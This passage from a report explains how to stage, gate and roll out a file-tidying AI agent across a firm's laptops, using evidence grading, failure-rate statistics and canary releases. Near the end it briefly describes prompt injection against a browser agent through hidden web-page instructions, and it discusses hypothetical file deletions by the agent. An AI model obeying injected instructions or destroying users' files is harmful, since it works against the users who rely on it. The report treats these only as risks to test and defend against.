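Singh and colleagues also describe a series of stages, each dropping an assumption the previous one relied on. An offline benchmark gives the system fixed inputs and scores its answers. In a simulation, the system's actions affect what it encounters next. The tester then connects the finished software to the simulation, and later adds real devices. In a supervised field trial, the system operates under real conditions with restricted powers. Monitoring continues after release because conditions may change.

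This series comes from robotics and industrial control, but the firm's own stages work similarly. At each move to the next stage, the tester should state which new assumption that stage tests and which new controls limit the damage. Later stages do not make earlier ones redundant. If two programs on a staff laptop interfere with each other and nobody logged the order of events, the tester may never find out why a file disappeared.

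### The weakest-link rule in practice

To apply the weakest-link rule, a reviewer grades up to 15 kinds of evidence, including observability, timing and containment, as strong, moderate, weak or absent. Unclear evidence counts as absent. The reviewer then identifies the kinds whose failure alone would invalidate the claim and gives the claim the lowest grade among them.

One worked example in the paper is the claim that an agent can safely use real accounts because it scored highly in WebArena, which has copies of websites, and ToolSandbox, which has simulated tools. Fixed tasks and complete logs can provide strong observability and reproducibility. But no evidence shows that permission checks would contain an agent logged in to a real account, so the grade for containment, and therefore for the whole claim, is "absent". The tests support only the narrower claim that the agent completes tasks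 with the powers it had in the sandbox. Singh and colleagues assigned these grades themselves, to configurations they specified for illustration, and ran no new experiments.

The rule helps testers choose what to test next. For example, testing the permission checks could change the grade, but running another thousand WebArena tasks would not.

The rule is too strict when a gap affects few machines or could do little harm. Suppose one of the 300 laptops has a kind of encrypted folder that nobody has tested. The claim about all 300 then gets the grade "absent", although even if the agent always failed on that laptop, the overall failure rate would rise by only a third of a percentage point. The firm can exclude that laptop and claim that the agent is safe on the other 299.

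A safeguard can also change what evidence is needed. If the agent's account cannot delete files and duplicates go to a holding folder, the firm can claim that no file is lost for good, even if the agent sometimes misjudges a duplicate. Singh and colleagues accept such arguments, but the firm would still have to show that the account cannot delete anything and that employees can get files back from the holding folder.

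The rule also leaves a lot to judgement. A reviewer who has never heard of junctions will not ask for evidence about them, and may grade the claim "strong" without it. Singh and colleagues forbid leaving out a kind of evidence because its grade is inconvenient, but that does not help if nobody thought of that kind of evidence. They also acknowledge that strong grades do not prove that the evidence is sufficient in combination. So a low grade is a good reason to wait, but even with a high grade, the firm needs to estimate how often the agent will fail before going ahead.

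### The failure rate across different machines

A failure rate always refers to some mix of uses. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly defines a model's reliability over an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of task comes up. The firm can do the same with machine states:

F = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

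Here F is the overall failure rate, each w is the share of laptops in a particular state, and each f is the agent's failure rate in that state. The shares add up to 1.

Suppose 8 per cent of the laptops have a link that leads out of the folder being tidied, and the agent deletes files through it in 25 per cent of runs on those laptops. If the agent never fails on the others, the overall failure rate is 0.08 × 0.25, or 2 per cent, which is six of the 300 laptops.

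A thousand clean runs in a container without links would show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate there is below about 0.3 per cent. The rate on the 8 per cent of laptops with links could still be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, because none of the runs included links. Even if the other 92 per cent of laptops behave exactly like the container, the firm can conclude only that the failure rate across all its laptops is below about 8.3 per cent (0.92 × 0.3 + 8).

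Running the agent ten times on a machine with a link would give a 94 per cent chance of seeing the fault at least once (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Running it once on each of 50 randomly chosen laptops would give only a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), and reaching 94 per cent would take about 142 laptops. Random laptops are still worth testing because they can reveal faults in states that nobody thought to set up.

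*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) makes the same point about tests that try to provoke harmful answers from a model. If all the harm lies in cases that are common in use but that the test almost never draws, a clean result puts no limit on the harm in use. Setting a limit requires an assumption that connects the test cases to the cases in use. The firm's laptop survey provides part of that connection by giving the shares in the formula.

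*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) draws a related distinction. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, benchmark accuracy is performance on a fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is an estimate for a broader population of similar questions. With better statistics, the firm can estimate how the agent would do on a thousand more folders like those in the container, but not how it would do on folders that, unlike those, contain a link.

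### How much a clean record proves

If an agent fails with probability p in each independent run, the probability of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5 per cent. It is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. The exact formula gives 2,995 clean runs for a limit of 0.1 per cent.

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a note on small medical trials, points out that the 3 in the rule depends on the confidence level. The number is about 1.6 for 80 per cent confidence and 4.6 for 99 per cent. After 40 clean runs on a spare laptop, the firm could be 80 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 4 per cent, and 95 per cent confident that it is below about 7 per cent.

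The rule assumes that the runs are independent and drawn from the intended use. The firm's 400 container runs are not fully independent, because they are 20 runs on each of 20 sets of files. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per set and ρ measures how strongly results within a set resemble one another. With m = 20 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the 400 runs count as about 138 independent runs, and the limit rises from 0.75 to about 2.2 per cent. If every run on the same set always had the same result, they would count as only 20, and the limit would be 14 per cent. Kaur describes the correction as rough, but it shows why adding sets of files is often more useful than adding runs on the same sets.

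A trial can allow for failures, but each one allowed raises the number of runs needed. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests the reliability of automated controllers, shows that 90 per cent confidence in a failure rate of at most 5 per cent takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two. The tester has to choose one of these before starting. If the tester plans 45 runs, then extends the trial to 77 after one failure and to 105 after another, an agent that fails 5 per cent of the time has about an 18 per cent chance of passing, instead of the intended 10 per cent.

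When no side effects are reported in a medical trial, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to tests of AI agents. A test script that checks only Documents will not detect files lost from Downloads, and an hour-long trial cannot show that an online service will erase a deleted file 30 days later.

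The strength of evidence needed depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur compares two possible failure rates, for example 1 per cent, which is too high, and 0.5 per cent, which is acceptable. Each clean run makes the lower rate slightly more likely. If the firm initially considers the two rates equally likely and thinks releasing a bad agent would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, it should wait until the odds against the higher rate reach 100 to 1, which takes 915 clean runs. If the acceptable rate were 0.1 per cent, the two rates would be easier to tell apart, and 509 clean runs would be enough. The firm has to choose the rates and judge how bad each mistake would be, and managers could reasonably disagree about both.

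### Comparing two stages on the same tasks

When the agent moves from the container to a virtual machine, the tester also wants to know whether it does worse there. The best way to find out is to run the same tasks in both places, since some tasks are much harder than others. Suppose the tester runs 200 tasks once in each:

| | Passes in the virtual machine | Fails in the virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
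| **Passes in the container** | 178 | 12 |
| **Fails in the container** | 3 | 7 |

The pass rate falls 4.5 points, from 95 to 90.5 per cent. The 185 tasks with the same result in both places don't show which place is harder. If the place made no difference, each of the other 15 would be as likely to pass only in the container as only in the virtual machine. Under that assumption, the exact McNemar test gives a probability of 0.035 for a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3, in either direction. If the tester ignored the pairing and compared 190 passes with 181, the probability would be about 0.08, and the drop would look more like chance.

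The drop is uncertain, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 1 to 8 points. The gate should therefore set a limit on the largest plausible drop. Requiring only that the difference not be statistically significant would be too weak, because a tester could meet that condition by running very few tasks.

The tester should also read the logs of the 12 tasks that failed only in the virtual machine. If nine of them involve a document open in Excel, the firm has one fault to fix. If they have nothing in common, some might also have failed on a second attempt in the container.

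### Gates for the tidying agent

Each gate between stages needs conditions for passing and stopping, and someone with the authority to apply them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends setting separate acceptance criteria for correctness, safety and compliance, and basing criteria on many runs instead of one. The firm's gates should measure harm separately from task success, because a 99 per cent success rate doesn't show whether the agent left the hundredth folder unsorted or destroyed it.

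The numbers in the following table are examples. The firm should fix its own before the first run.

| Stage | New assumption tested | Runs | Task condition | Harm condition | Stop at once if | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container | The agent can sort realistic numbers of files within the laptops' limits | 400, on 20 sets of files | 95% pass, and at least 80% on every set | No lost file | The agent tries to reach an address other than the model's | Tester |
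| Virtual machines | It can handle links, synchronisation, open files and other features of used computers | 300, on six machines | 90% pass | No lost file, on the machine or online | Traffic reaches an address not on the list | Head of IT |
| Spare laptop | It can cope with sleep, power loss and unplugged drives | 40 interrupted jobs | It finishes, or correctly reports where it stopped, in 36 | No lost or half-copied file after a second run | A stop method or a restore fails | Head of IT |
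| Proposals on staff laptops | It can judge real clutter | 30 laptops, 300 proposals checked on each | Employees accept 90% of the moves | No proposal to delete a file that the employee needs | The agent changes anything | Head of IT, after hearing the employees |
| Write access to Downloads | Its changes cause no trouble in daily work | The same 30 laptops, weekly for a month | 90% of employees keep the new order | Every file is in its new place or the holding folder | A file is missing from both | Head of IT |
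| Other laptops | The first 30 were typical | 12 more laptops a day | No more requests for help than on laptops still waiting | Every file is in its new place or the holding folder | A file is missing from both | Management |

The 300 runs on virtual machines are split equally among the six machines described earlier, which together cover every pair of ten features. Each feature is on three machines, so if none of the 150 runs on them fails, the upper limit on the failure rate with that feature is about 2 per cent. Some pairs are on only one machine, where 50 runs without a failure give a limit of about 6 per cent. The gate is therefore good at finding faults that occur often in a particular state, like the deletions through links, but it can easily miss rare ones.

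Requiring zero losses will also stop some good agents from advancing. An agent that loses a file in 0.1 per cent of runs has a 26 per cent chance of losing at least one in 300 runs. The tester should still find the cause of the loss, have the developers fix it and run the stage again, rather than dismiss it as bad luck.

Some results fall between a pass and a failure. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing new versions of agents, has three outcomes: release, block, or refer to a person. It refers a version if the statistics are inconclusive or the tests covered too little. Referral is sensible for task success, where a manager might accept a pass rate that could be 89 or 91 per cent. But if the evidence about harm is inconclusive, the firm should normally collect more of it.

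The people who built the agent should not decide whether it passes, since they have a stake in the result. Stopping a trial should require less authority than approving one, so any technician or employee who sees a stop condition should be able to end the trial without asking the person who approved it.

### Changes that send the agent back

A test result applies only to the version the firm tested. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes freezing an agent before its trials and treating any changed version as a new candidate. It also advises preventing the agent from changing itself during a limited release. For the tidying agent, this means turning off saved notes and new standing permissions until that release is complete.

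Starting again from the container after every small update would be impractical, so the firm needs rules for how far back each change sends the agent:

| Change | Return to |
|---|---|
| A new model, including one that the harness switches to during a job | The container, then every later stage |
| A harness update that affects tools, instructions or long conversations | The container and the virtual machines; proposals only on staff laptops until both pass |
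| A new major version of Windows or macOS, or a new synchronisation program | The virtual machines |
| A routine security update | Stored failure cases on one virtual machine |
| A new laptop model or new firmware | The spare laptop |
| Access to another folder, a shared drive or a browser | The survey of machine state, then the virtual machines |
| A feature on staff laptops that the survey missed | A virtual machine with that feature |
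| A lost file on a staff laptop | Proposals only on all laptops, and a virtual machine that reproduces the loss |

In Microsoft's experience, the operating system and the harness cause the most variation in agents' results. A harness update therefore deserves nearly as much caution as a new model. If the supplier can change the harness or the model without notice, the firm should run the same small test every morning, which would at least reveal large changes.

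The stored failure cases reduce the work these returns take. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) describes a scheme in which experts remove private details from each failure in use and turn it into a permanent test. The firm may update or retire a test that no longer applies, but may not drop one because the agent fails it. Each test runs several times and the agent must pass every time, which matters for faults that occur only sometimes, like the deletions through links.

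After a failure, the firm doesn't always have to withdraw the agent completely. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026), which deals with updates to robots and similar systems, distinguishes between removing a component immediately, returning it to an earlier stage, and restricting it to lower-risk environments. If losses occur only on laptops with links, the firm can remove write access on those and keep it on the others. But after the first loss it should stop the agent everywhere, because it won't yet know that links are the cause.

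### Releasing to a few machines first

Even a very low failure rate produces many failures at scale. If a larger company ran an agent on 1,000 machines, with 20 tasks a day on each, a failure rate of 0.1 per cent would mean 20 failures in 20,000 tasks every day. Showing that the rate is no higher than this takes 2,995 test runs without a failure. That is only about 15 per cent of one day's use, so the company will soon learn more from use than it did from all its tests.

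Software companies handle this problem with canary releases, which give a new version to a small share of users first. Google's *Canarying Releases* lists three requirements: a way to deploy the change to only some of the machines, a way to judge whether the change is good or bad, and a release process that uses that judgement.

With ten machines, the company would expect one failure every five days. It would need about 15 days, or 3,000 tasks, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. With 50 machines, it would need three days. Štěpán Davidovič, a Google engineer whose talk New Relic summarises, describes this as a trade-off between the length of a canary release, its size and the choice of measurements. A larger group represents the users better but exposes more of them to a bad version.

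A small first group is useful mainly because people notice failures late. If two days pass before someone reports a missing file and the company stops the agent, about 40 tasks will fail in that time on 1,000 machines, but probably at most one on ten.

Ten randomly chosen machines may all lack the feature that causes trouble. If 8 per cent of machines have a link leading out of the tidied folder, there is a 43 per cent chance that none of the ten will have one. The company should use its survey to include machines with links, full disks and other risky features, provided their backups are in order.

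It also needs a comparison group, because people lose files without any help from an agent. The system described in ACM Queue (2018) checks whether machines with the new version are doing meaningfully worse than machines without it. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to a release tool, recommends installing a fresh copy of the old version on an equal number of machines at the same time, so that the two groups differ only in version. For an agent's first release, the comparison group is similar employees who do not have the agent yet.

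This comparison suits gradual problems, such as slower work or more calls to the help desk, but not serious harm. An agent that destroys photo collections is unacceptable even if it destroys no more than the old one did. Spinnaker lets a company mark a measurement as critical, so that a bad result fails the release whatever the other scores are. Missing files should be marked as critical. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) suggests further triggers for withdrawing an agent, including signs of leaked data and an unusual pattern of tool use. If the tidying agent suddenly issues ten times as many delete commands as usual, the firm can stop it before anyone reports a loss.

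Anthropic took this approach with Claude for Chrome, an agent that works in a user's browser. One danger is prompt injection, in which a web page contains hidden instructions for the agent. New defences had reduced the success rate of four browser-specific attack types from 35.7 per cent to zero, but Anthropic still began with a limited preview because its own tests could not reproduce the requests people make, the sites they visit or the malicious content they find there. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* later reported that no attack in an evaluation first developed for the pilot had succeeded against three newer models. That is a good result, but attackers keep inventing new methods, and the evaluation does not measure how often attacks invented after it was designed would succeed.

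### The cost of staging, and which stages to skip

One objection is that these stages take too long. The container runs take a night, the virtual machine runs perhaps two days, and the spare laptop tests two weeks at four interrupted jobs a day. If the proposal stage takes another two weeks, the stage with write access to Downloads a month, and the rollout to the remaining 270 laptops 23 working days, the whole process lasts about three months. During that time, employees sort their own files, and a competitor may already be using the agent.

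*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* claims that failures found in a realistic test environment are orders of magnitude cheaper to fix than those found in use. That is probably an exaggeration for a single misplaced folder, because a developer has to find the fault in either case, but it is more plausible for damage that spreads or cannot be undone. The navigation app company Waze estimates that canary releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, according to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*. That article promotes a tool for such releases, and even by its figure most incidents would still happen.

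A firm can skip some stages. Skipping the container stage mainly adds time and expense, because virtual machines can run all the same tests. A firm with 20 laptops and an agent that already works fairly well might reasonably start with virtual machines, though its developers would wait longer to find out whether a correction worked because each run takes longer.

Skipping the virtual machines is riskier. With the link fault described above, the firm should expect to damage six laptops. Restoring them would take about 18 hours of laptop time (three hours each), and the employees would lose any work since the last backup. Ten runs on a seeded machine would probably have found the fault in a day. The firm could instead exclude the 24 laptops with links, but those employees would have to do without the agent, and the other untested features would remain a risk.

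Testing on the spare laptop matters less if the agent's jobs last a few seconds and involve no external drives. The tester can imitate a power failure by switching off a virtual machine mid-job, but can't use one to imitate how a particular laptop goes to sleep and wakes up. If the firm skips this stage, it should tell employees to keep their laptops open and plugged in while the agent works, though some will probably forget.

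An agent that cannot change anything may need very little of this process. *Evidence-Governed Adoption* suggests that sending part of the traffic to a new version may be enough for an agent that only reads and summarises. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends release criteria that depend on an agent's autonomy, the sensitivity of its work and the range of things it can do. For the tidying agent, the simplest way to shorten the process may be to keep it at the proposal stage, where a short program makes the changes that employees approve. Every employee would then have to spend perhaps half an hour checking a list each time the agent runs, or about 150 hours across the firm.
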